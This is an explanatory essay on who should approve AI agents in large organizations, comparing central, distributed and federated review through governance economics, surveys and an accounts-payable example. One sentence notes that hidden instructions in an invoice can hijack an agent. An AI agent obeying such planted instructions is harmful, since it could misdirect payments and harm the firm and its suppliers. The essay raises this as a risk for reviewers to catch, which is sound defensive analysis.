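# Central versus distributed approval of AI agents inside large organizations

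## What is being approved, and who can approve it

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database, a browser or a payment system. Organizations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Approving an agent means allowing it to run with specific data, tools and permissions for a specific purpose. A large organization can give that decision to a central review board, leave it to the team that wants the agent, or divide the authority between them.

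A central board far from the work may turn down a useful agent or take so long that the team gives up, while a team that judges its own project may miss harm to other people. Hardly anyone has compared these arrangements directly for AI agents, so much of the relevant evidence comes from older, similar problems, such as how banks check their quantitative models and how hospital committees vet clinical AI.

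### What the approver is looking at

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Other software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. A system without the loop, such as a single prompt that summarizes a document, is not an agent under this definition.

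Suppose a manufacturer's finance department wants an agent to handle accounts payable, the bills the company owes its suppliers. The agent would read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order and release the payment if they match. An ordinary program for this job follows rules that a programmer wrote and a tester can work through. A predictive model might score each invoice for the chance of fraud, but a clerk would decide what to do next. The agent makes the payment itself, so if it misreads an invoice, the money is gone before anyone looks at the output, unless someone has added a checkpoint before payment.

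An agent's behavior also depends on its permissions. If it can only read invoices and orders, about the worst it can do is propose a bad match. If the same model, with the same instructions, can also edit suppliers' bank details and release funds, it can send a large sum to a stranger. An approver who reviews only the model therefore misses much of the risk. The consultancy BCG warns of a related problem, in which one team builds an agent for one use, another team reuses it for something else, and nobody reviews the permissions that come with it.

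When a supplier replaces an agent's language model or an engineer adds a tool, last month's tests no longer describe the agent in use. Developers of ordinary software can usually list what they changed, but no complete list exists of how a new language model will behave differently. Reid and colleagues point out that these models can react to small differences in the wording of a prompt, and that in many settings succeeding on every trial matters more than being able to succeed once. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics, puts the average useful life of an AI model at roughly 14 months. The arrival of better models was the main reason for retiring one, according to 71% of the executives.

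Someone approving the accounts-payable agent therefore has at least six things to settle:

- its purpose, for instance paying existing suppliers against existing orders, while people keep the job of signing up new suppliers;
- its data: invoices, orders and the supplier file, but not payroll;
- its tools, and above all whether it may release a payment or only propose one, and whether it may change a bank account number;
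- a spending limit, say $5,000 per invoice with a daily ceiling, and a separate cap on what the agent itself may cost to run;
- an owner, meaning a named person who answers for what it does;
- the conditions for stopping it, such as a duplicate payment or an unannounced change of model, and who may act on them.

The question about tools involves an old accounting rule, the separation of duties, under which no single actor should both initiate and approve a consequential action. An agent that both matches an invoice and releases the payment breaks this rule. One solution is for a person to release any payment above the limit. Reid and colleagues think organizations should extend rules of this kind to agents instead of inventing new ones. They add that the analogy with employees doesn't always hold, since an agent can do damage faster than a person can step in, and many copies of one agent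 will repeat the same flaw.

### Four powers and three arrangements

Approving AI agents involves four powers that different people can hold. The first is setting the rules, such as a ban on agents editing bank details. The second is deciding individual cases, such as whether a particular agent may pay invoices up to $5,000. The third is seeing which agents are running, usually through an agent register, which lists the organization's agents with an owner, purpose and permissions for each. The fourth is stopping an agent, at any hour if necessary. A finance director might well decide whether an agent may pay invoices, while the security department has the power to stop it.

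Under central approval, one body for the whole organization decides on each agent before anyone uses it. Under distributed approval, the team or business unit that will use the agent decides for itself. Under federated approval, a central body sets rules and decides the riskiest cases, and teams decide the rest within those rules. The three definitions differ mainly in who decides on an individual agent. The other cells in the table show the usual pattern, but real firms depart from it.

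| Arrangement | Sets the rules | Decides the single case | Sees what runs | Can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Central body | Central body, every time | Central body | Central body |
| Distributed | Each team or unit | The team that will use the agent | The team | The team |
| Federated | Central body | Central body for the riskiest, teams for the rest | Both | Teams first, central body for serious events |

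Firms argued over who should control computing decisions long before AI agents. *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004), which draws on work with Jeanne Ross, sorts firms into six types by who has the right to make each kind of IT decision, as distinct from giving input. In a business monarchy, senior executives decide, and in an IT monarchy, IT executives do. In a feudal firm, each business unit decides for itself. In a federal firm, the center and the business units decide jointly. In a duopoly, IT and one business group decide together, and in an anarchy, each user decides alone.

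Central approval derives from Weill's monarchy types, and distributed approval from his feudal and anarchic types. Federated approval borrows from his federal type but gives each level its own cases. In Weill's federal firms, the center and the units had to agree on the same decisions, and he thought this was probably the hardest type to operate because the two levels want different things. Dividing the cases avoids some of the bargaining, but much of it would probably recur as arguments over which level should decide which cases.

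Weill's 2002 survey covered 256 enterprises in 23 countries, and nearly all the respondents were chief information officers. In 73% of the enterprises, IT executives alone decided on IT architecture, the technical standards for the whole firm. Decisions about which applications the business needed were less uniform. Corporate executives and business units made them together in 30% of enterprises, IT executives and one other group did in 27%, and business units decided for themselves in 18%. Senior business executives or IT executives decided alone in only 20%. An accounts-payable agent raises both an architecture question, whether it may connect to the payment system, and a business question, whether accounts payable needs an agent at all. Firms in 2002 mostly gave those questions to different people. Some of the current disagreement over agents probably comes from putting both questions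 on one approval form.

Weill's findings on performance don't show that either central or distributed decision-making is better overall. Firms that led on growth left more decisions to their business units, and firms that led on profit centralized more, but these are correlations, and a firm may well choose its arrangement to suit its strategy. Weill and Ross, in *A Matrixed Approach to Designing IT Governance*, likewise found no single best formula across almost 300 enterprises. The best predictor of good governance in Weill's survey was the share of senior managers who could describe how their firm governed IT, which averaged 38%. That result also calls for some caution, because each firm's chief information officer supplied both that share and the rating of how well governance worked.

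One of Weill's comparisons fits the accounts-payable agent. A chief financial officer decides who may sign checks, for how much, and how they will be held accountable, rather than signing every check.

### The case for each side

BCG argues for central control. A large company runs dozens of software platforms, each with its own agents and rules, and BCG says that no one can then see what all the agents are doing or what they cost in total. It recommends a single layer of control above every platform. This layer gives each agent a traceable identity, enters it in a common register, blocks forbidden actions as they happen and can shut an agent down. BCG's example is a biopharmaceutical company with hundreds of agents, where governing each platform separately had led to duplicated work and inconsistent standards. BCG reports a twelve-month plan from that company and some lessons about getting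 staff to adopt it, but no measured fall in incidents.

BCG's argument supports central governance more than central approval. It says architecture review boards and manual signoffs slow every team, and it wants to replace them with ready-made templates that include identity, registration and monitoring. It says these templates cut the time to set up an agent from weeks to a day. The center would set the rules, monitor the agents and be able to stop them, while the template would largely replace case-by-case approval. The finance team would build its agent from the template, and the payment system would block any call outside policy. That may work well for access and logging, but a template can only confirm that an agent has an owner and a log. Somebody still has to judge whether the agent should pay suppliers without human review.

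*Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, argues for letting teams decide. It recommends "self-service first" under a central council that sets minimum standards, keeps the register and holds a kill switch for emergencies that threaten the whole enterprise. Each business unit names a lead, who sets the permissions of its agents and responds first when one misbehaves. A team may launch an agent without council review if the agent cannot modify data outside the unit and its failure could not hurt another unit or anyone outside the company. The council would review the accounts-payable agent, because its failure could hurt suppliers. A version that only flagged mismatches to the finance staff could probably launch without that review.

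AWS mainly argues that if the approved route is slower than the workaround, teams will take the workaround and the council will lose sight of them. AWS's own interviews with 154 executives support this. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS therefore treats central control as a stage that most firms should outgrow, with exceptions for those under strict regulation, such as export control or health privacy law. It suggests signs that a firm is ready to move on, including two quarters without a critical incident and more than 90% of agents on the register. But two such quarters are weak evidence about a failure that might happen once in several years, and a firm can't calculate its registration rate without first finding the agents that nobody registered.

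BCG advises clients on building the kind of control layer it describes, and AWS rents out the kind of platform its self-service approach would run on. Neither has much reason to conclude that a firm needs fewer agents, or that a small committee with a spreadsheet would be enough. IBM, also a vendor, recommends a federated model. In support, it reports that firms with control designed into their systems run 16 times as many agents as firms that rely on manual governance, and have operating margins 18% higher. Rich firms with good engineers could easily have both the controls and the higher margins, so these figures don't show that one caused the other.

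Despite their different slogans, BCG and AWS would both centralize the rules, the register and an off switch, and neither wants a board that reads every application. For individual cases, AWS keeps a council to judge agents whose mistakes would affect others, whereas BCG relies mostly on limits that software enforces. The case for having a board review every application comes chiefly from regulated industries.

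### How many agents, and who approves them

Whether a board could read everything depends on the number of agents, and survey estimates of that number differ widely. IBM's respondents, surveyed between January and April 2026, expected an average of 1,661 agents per enterprise by 2027, 38% more than they had, which implies about 1,200 at the time. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, based on a survey of 1,050 IT leaders in October and November 2025, gives an average of 12. The software vendor Jitterbit (2026) gives 28. IBM and Salesforce both publish their methods, and their definitions of an agent are fairly similar.

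Size explains part of the gap. IBM's firms averaged 33,500 employees, while Salesforce set its minimum at 1,000. A few months of growth cannot explain a hundredfold difference. Most likely, some respondents counted every personal assistant and running copy, while others counted products. IBM's figures also seem inconsistent, because expected growth ranges from 60% to 87% across regions but is only 38% overall. Many of the systems firms count may not be agents in the strict sense. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), 51% of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 24% had deployed anything that met the report's test for a true agent. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a study of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HfS Research in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents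 did simple, rules-based tasks.

A very large company probably has hundreds of agents and could plausibly have a thousand or more. A central board's workload depends heavily on that number. If 1,200 agents each change models every 14 months, the board has to review about 86 changed agents a month, or four each working day, in addition to new applications. With 12 agents, it would review fewer than one a month.

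There is less data on who approves agents. The closest figure is Salesforce's finding that 54% of organizations have a central governance framework for agents, which MuleSoft, its integration business, describes as formal policies plus oversight from a dedicated team or board. That description would fit both a firm whose board decides every case and one whose board only writes the rules. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* found that just 4% of respondents named the chief AI officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments, but buying AI and approving an agent are different decisions, even if they overlap in practice. Salesforce's respondents said that 36% of their agents came ready-made from software suppliers and another 34% came embedded in enterprise platforms. AWS notes that suppliers switch on many such agents by default, in which case it may be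 that nobody approves them.

Organizations' ability to monitor and stop agents seems weaker than their ability to make rules for them. In IBM's survey, 70% of technology leaders said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it. In another survey, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 6% could monitor, detect and recover from problems across most or all of their agents.

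## How the choice of approver changes the mistakes that are made

People who approve AI agents will sometimes approve one that does more harm than good (a false approval) or refuse one that would do more good than harm (a false refusal). False approvals tend to be discovered because someone has to explain the harm, such as a payment that an accounts-payable agent made to a stranger. Hardly anyone notices a false refusal, since the agent never runs. Adding or removing an approver usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and a simple economic model shows when that is worthwhile.

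### One approval, two approvals, or either of two

In their 1985 working paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing people who judge projects imperfectly. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one accept it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge separately, so a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other accepts it. They were mainly thinking of bureaucratic and market economies, but they said the analysis also applied inside large companies.

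Compared with relying on one reviewer, requiring two reviewers to approve an agent lets through fewer good agents and fewer bad ones, while accepting approval from either of the two lets through more of both. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts a given proposal with probability p. Both accept it with probability p². If either approval is enough, the first reviewer accepts with probability p, and the second accepts after the first rejects with probability (1 − p)p, for a total of p(2 − p). Unless p is 0 or 1, p² is smaller than p and p(2 − p) is larger.

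In this example, 80 of 100 proposed agents are good, and each reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If two reviewers must both approve an agent, 81% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones get through. If approval from either reviewer is enough, 99% of the good ones and 36% of the bad ones get through. The table also shows the firm's net result if each approved good agent gains it 1 and each approved bad one loses it L.

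| Rule | Good agents approved | Bad agents approved | Net if L = 1 | Net if L = 2.25 | Net if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 4 | 68 | 63 | −8 |
| Both must approve | 64.8 | 0.8 | 64 | 63 | 48.8 |
| Either may approve | 79.2 | 7.2 | 72 | 63 | −64.8 |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring a second approval rejects 7.2 more good agents and 3.2 more bad ones. This is worthwhile if L, the harm from a bad agent relative to the benefit of a good one, is above 2.25 (7.2/3.2). Letting a second reviewer overturn a refusal approves 7.2 more good agents and 3.2 more bad ones, so it is worthwhile if L is below 2.25. The threshold is the same because the second reviewer changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the first. As Sah and Stiglitz explain, the choice between the two systems depends on how to treat mixed reviews. Here 14.4 good agents and 6.4 bad ones would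 get one yes and one no, so the odds that a disputed agent is good are 2.25 to 1.

An agent that drafts internal meeting notes might have an L below 1, while one that can edit suppliers' bank details could have an L in the hundreds. This is a reason to use different rules for different stakes. Requiring both reviewers to approve also takes more work than letting either approve, because the second reviewer reads the 76 proposals that the first accepted instead of the 24 that the first refused.

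Central approval resembles a hierarchy if teams screen their own ideas before sending them to the board. Distributed approval is a single review if only one team could want the agent, but it becomes a polyarchy when a supplier can offer the same agent to many teams. If ten business units independently consider a bad agent, and each would accept 20% of bad agents, the chance that at least one accepts it is 89%.

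Firms can also use rules between these extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of each evaluation. In the example, if a third reviewer settled disagreements, the firm would approve 97.2% of good agents and 10.4% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. The third reviewer would read about 21 proposals. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites work by Christensen and Knudsen on such intermediate structures, which can reach combinations of error rates that neither pure form can, but require consulting more people.

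The model's basic prediction has some empirical support. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felipe Csaszar, which found that mutual funds requiring more agreement among their managers bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. But fund managers choose among many similar stocks and soon see the results, so their errors are easier to count than those of a board reviewing AI agents.

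### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The arithmetic above assumes independent errors, but two members of a review board often read the same supplier documents and lack the same expertise. If their decisions on a proposal have a correlation of r, the chance that both accept it rises from p² to p² + rp(1 − p), and the chance that at least one accepts it falls by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a second reviewer takes as much work as before but changes the number of agents accepted by only half as much as it would if their errors were independent. Requiring both approvals lets through 68.4 good agents and 2.4 bad ones, and requiring only one lets through 75.6 good agents and 5.6 bad ones.

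The turning point stays at 2.25 if the correlation is the same for good and bad agents, but the correlation may well differ. If neither reviewer knows that hidden instructions in an invoice can hijack an agent, they will tend to miss the same bad agents while still disagreeing about good ones. With a correlation of 0.75 on bad agents and 0.25 on good ones, requiring a second approval blocks 5.4 good agents to stop 0.8 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if L is above 6.75.

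Language models share many errors, which is a serious problem for firms that may want to use them as reviewers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on fact checking, mathematics, computer code and common misconceptions. Asking the same model again mostly reproduced its errors. The underlying judgments of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At correlations in the range they measured, a majority vote among reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would still have between 21% and 90% of a single reviewer's error rate, no matter how many reviewers were added.

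Li and Hai also compared ways of choosing how many approvals to require. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number according to how much worse one mistake is than the other reduced the loss to 52.50, and also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77. A firm that has never estimated L would therefore probably gain more from estimating it than from studying how its reviewers' errors overlap. The experiment didn't include human reviewers, whose errors may overlap more or less than the models' did.

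Reviewers also behave differently when they know that someone else will check their work. In the second part of their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how good a project must look before accepting it. Reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower standard because another reviewer will check the project. At the extreme, a team that leaves all the judgment to the board forwards every agent, and the two approvals together let through the same 72 good and 4 bad agents as the board's approval alone.

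This adjustment can reverse which structure does better in the model. With fixed standards, a worse set of proposals favors the hierarchy. But when reviewers could adjust their standards, in a case with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy earned more if fewer than half the proposals were good. A firm whose teams propose many poor agents would therefore need to know how those teams would respond to another layer of approval before concluding that it needs one.

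### When other people bear the loss

So far the reviewers have all wanted what is best for the firm. A team deciding on its own agent may not, because some of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a successful agent gains the firm 1, a failed one loses it 20, and the chance of failure is q. The firm should launch the agent if 1 − q is greater than 20q, which means q is below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

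Suppose the finance team gets all the benefit but bears only a quarter of the loss, because the treasury, the legal department and the suppliers bear the rest. If q is the chance of failure, the team compares an expected gain of 1 − q with an expected loss of 5q, and launches the agent if q is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. At a 10% chance of failure, the team expects to gain 0.4 while the firm as a whole expects to lose 1.1. Better testing wouldn't fix this, because a team that knew the chance was exactly 10% would still go ahead.

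The problem arises because the team gets a larger share of the benefit than of the loss. If it also got only a quarter of the benefit, it would make the same choice as the firm. A central board can have the opposite mismatch. Suppose its members are blamed for the whole loss but credited with only a tenth of the benefit. They will refuse any agent with more than about a 0.5% chance of failure, including many that the firm should want. Moving the decision to the board could then replace false approvals with false refusals.

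The firm could in principle charge the team for all the harm its agent does, but few teams have a budget that could cover a very large loss. Bester (2004) points out in *Externalities and the Allocation of Decision Rights* that tying managers' pay to uncertain results also makes them carry risk, which a firm must pay them extra to accept. In his model, a manager bears the cost of a project while the owner gets the output. This differs from a team harming its neighbors, but the difficulty with pay would be similar.

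A firm can instead give the decision to the party with the most at stake, as Bester (2005) recommends in *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*. For the accounts-payable agent, that might be the treasury, which manages the company's cash, rather than the finance team or a general AI board. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, observe that firms have traditionally centralized decisions that affect the whole company, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, and have often left manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. Similarly, AWS exempts agents from council review if their failure could not hurt anyone outside the unit.

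### What the team knows and the board doesn't

The best argument for letting the team decide is that it knows more about the work. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that the people who have it can't pass all of it to a central planner. An approval form is likely to leave out this kind of knowledge. For example, a clerk in accounts payable may know that one supplier always splits an order into two identical invoices, so an agent trained to block duplicates would stop a payment the company owes.

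A team's local knowledge and its bias can both affect the same decision. Suppose the team accepts 95% of good agents, because it understands the work, and 35% of bad ones, because it doesn't bear the whole loss. A distant and cautious board accepts 80% of good agents and 10% of bad ones. If 80 of 100 proposals are good, and each good agent accepted gains 1 unit while each bad one loses L, the team's net result is 76 − 7L and the board's is 64 − 2L. The team does better only if L is below 2.4.

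A compromise in which the team tells the board what it knows and the board decides often works badly, for reasons Aghion and Tirole explain. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. A superior who has learned enough picks the project she prefers. One who hasn't will accept the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough that she expects to gain from it. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

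A central board that oversees 1,200 agents, and has about four changed ones to review every working day, could easily lack the time to read every file. Suppose teams forward the 72 good and 4 bad agents they have accepted, and the board reads one file in five and approves the rest unread. It would stop an average of 0.64 bad agents, compared with 3.2 if it read everything. Approving unread files makes sense only if L is below 18, because the benefit of the 72 good agents must exceed the harm from the 4 bad ones. At an L of 20, the board should refuse every file it hasn't read, even though it would refuse many good agents as a result.

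Central authority also affects how hard the team works on its proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's reward for learning more shrinks as the superior becomes more likely to overrule him. If the board knows enough to impose its own choice half the time, the team gains half as much from finding out which version of the agent it prefers. The team may also leave awkward facts off the form, because a better-informed board is more likely to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole favor leaving the decision with the superior when he already knows the subject well. A security department, for example, may understand how criminals steal payment credentials much better than the finance team does, even if it knows little about invoices.

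### Taking advice, delegating and keeping a veto

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares asking a better-informed but biased subordinate for advice with letting the subordinate decide. The subordinate will slant the advice, so the superior loses information by keeping control. If she delegates, the decision uses all the information but leans toward the subordinate's preferences. Dessein finds that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

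How strongly Dessein's result supports distributed approval depends on the kind of decision. In his model, the subordinate chooses a point on a continuous scale, such as the size of a budget. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study a yes-or-no decision and find that the advantage of delegation disappears. When the superior has no information of her own, taking advice and delegating produce the same result if the subordinate's bias is small. If the bias is large, she should neither follow the advice nor delegate.

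In the simplest version of the model, the subordinate's evidence ranges from worthless to conclusive. If 80% of agents are good and a failure costs 20 times what a success gains, a board that knows nothing itself should follow the finance team's recommendation only if the team bears at least 40% of the loss. The team in the example bears 25%, so the board should refuse everything it proposes. The exact threshold depends on how good the team's evidence is, but a large enough bias can make even a well-informed team's recommendation useless.

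Garfagnini and colleagues find that a board with some evidence of its own should hear the team's recommendation and then decide. This works better than requiring separate yes votes from the team and the board, because a team has less reason to be careful when its vote can't launch the agent by itself. If the team can only recommend yes or no, the board does equally well by delegating doubtful cases to the team. Taking advice works better than delegating those cases when the team can grade its recommendation, for instance as strong, weak or negative.

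A veto may also discourage bad proposals before anyone submits them. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto works better than delegation if it leads subordinates to drop poor projects they would otherwise have carried out and such projects are common enough. A board that rarely refuses anything could therefore still be useful, but its refusal rate alone doesn't show whether it is deterring bad proposals or approving everything unread.

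Approving an agent involves both yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the accounts-payable agent may release money, and choices from a range, such as the size of its invoice limit. The models give some support to having a board decide on payment authority after hearing from the finance team, and to letting the team choose the limit, provided that the team would bear most of the losses from a bad choice.

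### Coordination between teams

The need to coordinate different teams' agents may favor central approval. If the finance and purchasing departments both run agents that update the supplier file, the agents have to use compatible records. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models coordination between two divisions that each know their own circumstances and care more about their own profits than the firm's.

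Under central control, each manager expects headquarters to impose a compromise and exaggerates the division's needs to pull that compromise in its favor. The exaggeration gets worse as coordination becomes more important, because headquarters then pays less attention to local differences. When the divisions decide for themselves, exaggeration falls as coordination becomes more important, because each manager fears a damaging clash and listens more carefully to the other. Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the gap shrinks toward zero as coordination matters more. Decentralization can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, as long as the managers' interests are close enough.

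Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a General Technical Committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. Division managers kept their authority. A similar forum might be enough for finance and purchasing to agree on a format for supplier records, since a mismatch would hurt both. It would help much less with a finance agent that exposes the legal department to lawsuits, because finance could ignore the problem with little harm to itself.

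### A field experiment

Most of this literature is theoretical, but one large experiment moved authority from the people who check decisions to the people who make them. Bandiera, Best and colleagues ran it with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2021). Giving officers more autonomy from their monitors reduced the prices they paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, so some of the benefit came from less waiting. Performance pay had little effect, except where the monitor didn't delay approvals.

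The result is evidence that a prior check can do harm. But a poor purchase of office supplies wastes a limited amount of money, and an auditor can compare the price afterward, whereas a bad AI agent may repeat its error thousands of times or harm people outside the department. In an article on the experiment, the research site VoxDev recommends combining autonomy with rigorous audits after purchase, and warns that more autonomy might in time attract dishonest officers. The experiment is most relevant to agents whose mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse.

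### Facts that would decide the matter

These models greatly simplify approval. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the return on one project doesn't depend on which others go ahead, but AI agents share data and systems, and a flaw in one language model can affect every agent built on it. The models mostly treat approval as a single decision, although a supplier may replace an agent's language model a few months later. They also leave out losses from delay and the possibility that people will bypass the process. The worked examples give every bad agent the same L, but most real failures are probably minor and a few are ruinous, so an average taken from a year without a ruinous failure could be far too low.

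An organization could try to find out how often agents turn out to be good when reviewers disagree about them. It could give the same 100 proposals to two reviewers who don't confer, then test the disputed agents on copies of real invoices, with no access to money. If good agents outnumber bad ones by more than L to 1, where L is the loss from a bad agent divided by the gain from a good one, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, the organization should require two. These tests will miss rare failures, so for an agent that can move large sums, the estimate of L matters more than the count of good and bad agents.

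The firm could use past incidents to work out how much of the loss fell on the team that made the decision and how much on everyone else. The larger the share that fell on others, the weaker the case for letting the team decide alone. The firm could also check the board's records to see how many files its members read properly and how often their questions led a team to change an agent. If the board approves most files unread, the teams are in effect already making the decisions, and the firm will have to give the board more time or fewer cases if it wants a second opinion.

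## What waiting for approval costs

Even a board that makes good decisions can cost a firm money by making them late. While an accounts-payable agent is awaiting approval, clerks go on matching invoices by hand. Some teams will give up waiting and launch their agents without permission. How long teams wait depends heavily on the board's spare capacity.

### Why a nearly full board is so slow

Suppose a board has the capacity to decide an average of 10 cases a week. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the mean time from submission to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks, where capacity and arrivals are both weekly rates. Multiplying that time by the arrival rate gives the average number of cases pending.

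| Proposals per week | Mean time to a decision | Cases pending on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| More than 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 8 proposals a week to 9.5 adds 19% to the board's work but quadruples the delay. A board with time to spare can catch up after a busy week, but it can't use a quiet week to decide on proposals that nobody has submitted yet. As the number of proposals approaches the most the board can handle, it has fewer chances to catch up.

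At 12 proposals a week, the backlog grows by 2 a week. After a year it stands at about 104, and a new proposal waits more than ten weeks. If the business units then start deciding three quarters of the proposals themselves, the board receives only 3 a week. It clears the backlog in about 15 weeks, after which the mean time to a decision is one day.

This assumes the cases left for the board are no harder than the others, but they would probably be the riskiest. If each takes 2.5 times as long as an average case, the board can decide only 4 a week and the mean time is a week. If each takes more than about 3.3 times as long, the board falls behind again.

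Hiring more reviewers would also work. A board that could decide 14 cases a week would handle 12 arrivals with a mean time of half a week, so central approval doesn't have to cause long delays. A shared queue also makes better use of reviewers. If the firm replaced its 10-a-week board with ten local reviewers, each able to decide one case a week and receiving 0.8, the total work and capacity would be the same as for a board receiving 8 a week. But the mean time would be five weeks instead of half a week, because a free reviewer in one unit couldn't help a busy one in another. Distributing approval shortens the wait only if it adds reviewing time or if local people need less time per case, which they may well do because they already know the work.

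The model assumes that proposals arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most cases are quick and a few are very long, that one board reviews them in order, and that nobody gives up. In practice, proposals may bunch when a popular new AI model comes out, which makes delays worse. Teams that give up shorten the queue, but the firm still loses the agents they wanted. If every case took the same amount of time, the wait before the board started on a case would be half as long. The exact figures are unreliable for any real board, but waits would still rise steeply near capacity as long as the workload is irregular.

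### How long AI approvals take

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet from a research center at MIT, gives the most detailed account of waiting for approval. They interviewed 17 leaders at a global financial services firm they call FinCo. Its regional committees met monthly to consider low-risk and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones. On that schedule, a proposal submitted at a random time would wait an average of two weeks for a monthly meeting and more than six weeks for a quarterly one, even with no backlog.

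At FinCo, a low-risk prototype of an agent that used no sensitive data took six months to get approved. Employees also needed approval from the legal team and a committee to use FinCo's internal chat tool, although it already masked personal data and blocked outgoing internet traffic. In their briefing, van der Meulen and colleagues found that low-risk proposals moved no faster than high-risk ones. But the prototype is a single example, perhaps chosen because it was extreme, and the briefing doesn't give an average approval time or the approval time after FinCo's reforms. Member companies fund the center that published the briefing.

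Surveys cover more firms but mostly measure more than approval time. ModelOp's *The Expanding AI Enterprise 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 100 AI leaders, reports that 60% of agentic projects reach production within three months, while higher-risk ones typically take 6 to 12 months. These times include building and testing, so a risky agent could take longer because it is harder to build. In the previous year's edition, 56% of respondents said a generative AI project took 6 to 18 months from intake to production. ModelOp sells AI governance software, so it benefits if firms think their existing process is too slow.

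AvePoint, which sells data management tools, reports in *Why 9 in 10 Organizations Delay AI Deployment by Almost 6 Months* (2026) that 86% of organizations had delayed deploying agents, mainly because of concerns about data security and data management. Some of those delays were probably worthwhile, such as time spent removing payroll files from a folder that an agent could read. The automation company Zapier found in *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* that, for 93% of leaders, governance constraints at least occasionally kept AI projects from reaching production. Approval boards are supposed to stop some projects, so this figure is of little use in judging whether governance is too strict.

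In research by G2, a marketplace for software reviews, 37% described adoption as slow and held back by bureaucratic approvals. Almost as many, 35%, blamed the need to prove value, train staff or educate stakeholders, which faster approval by the board would do little to address.

A firm can get better figures from its own records. DORA, a software research program at Google Cloud, recommends measuring how long changes wait for approval from outside bodies and, as approval moves closer to the work, how long they wait for local reviewers too. For AI agents, the firm would need to record when a team submits a proposal, when somebody first reads it and when the board decides. It should separately count the time the team spends answering questions, since a faster board wouldn't eliminate that.

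### When the wait is worth it

Long waits are especially harmful for AI because models become outdated quickly. In IBM's survey, the average model was useful for about 14 months. If a late start doesn't extend that period, an agent loses about 3% of its benefit to a two-week wait and 43% to a six-month wait.

Delay also makes a second reviewer harder to justify. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, a second approval was worthwhile if L, the harm from a bad agent relative to the benefit of a good one, was above 2.25. If the second approval also takes two weeks, the 64.8 good agents that pass together lose the benefit of 2.1 good agents, and L must be above 2.9. If it takes six months, L must be about 11 or more. The calculation ignores any harm avoided by delaying the bad agents that pass.

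A board that takes six months is therefore a poor choice for an agent that drafts meeting notes. For an agent that can edit suppliers' bank details, L might be in the hundreds, so the board could be worth having if it catches bad agents.

### Whether outside approval makes software safer

The closest large body of evidence on whether boards catch problems comes from software delivery, where many companies have a change advisory board that approves changes before they go live. *Chapter 7* of *Accelerate* (Nicole Forsgren and coauthors, 2018) compared four arrangements: approval of every change by a manager or board outside the team, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Outside approval of every change correlated with worse delivery performance, while outside approval for high-risk changes only had no significant correlation with performance. Teams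 with peer review or no approval process did better, according to Warne's *Book review* (2019), and boards didn't help stability.

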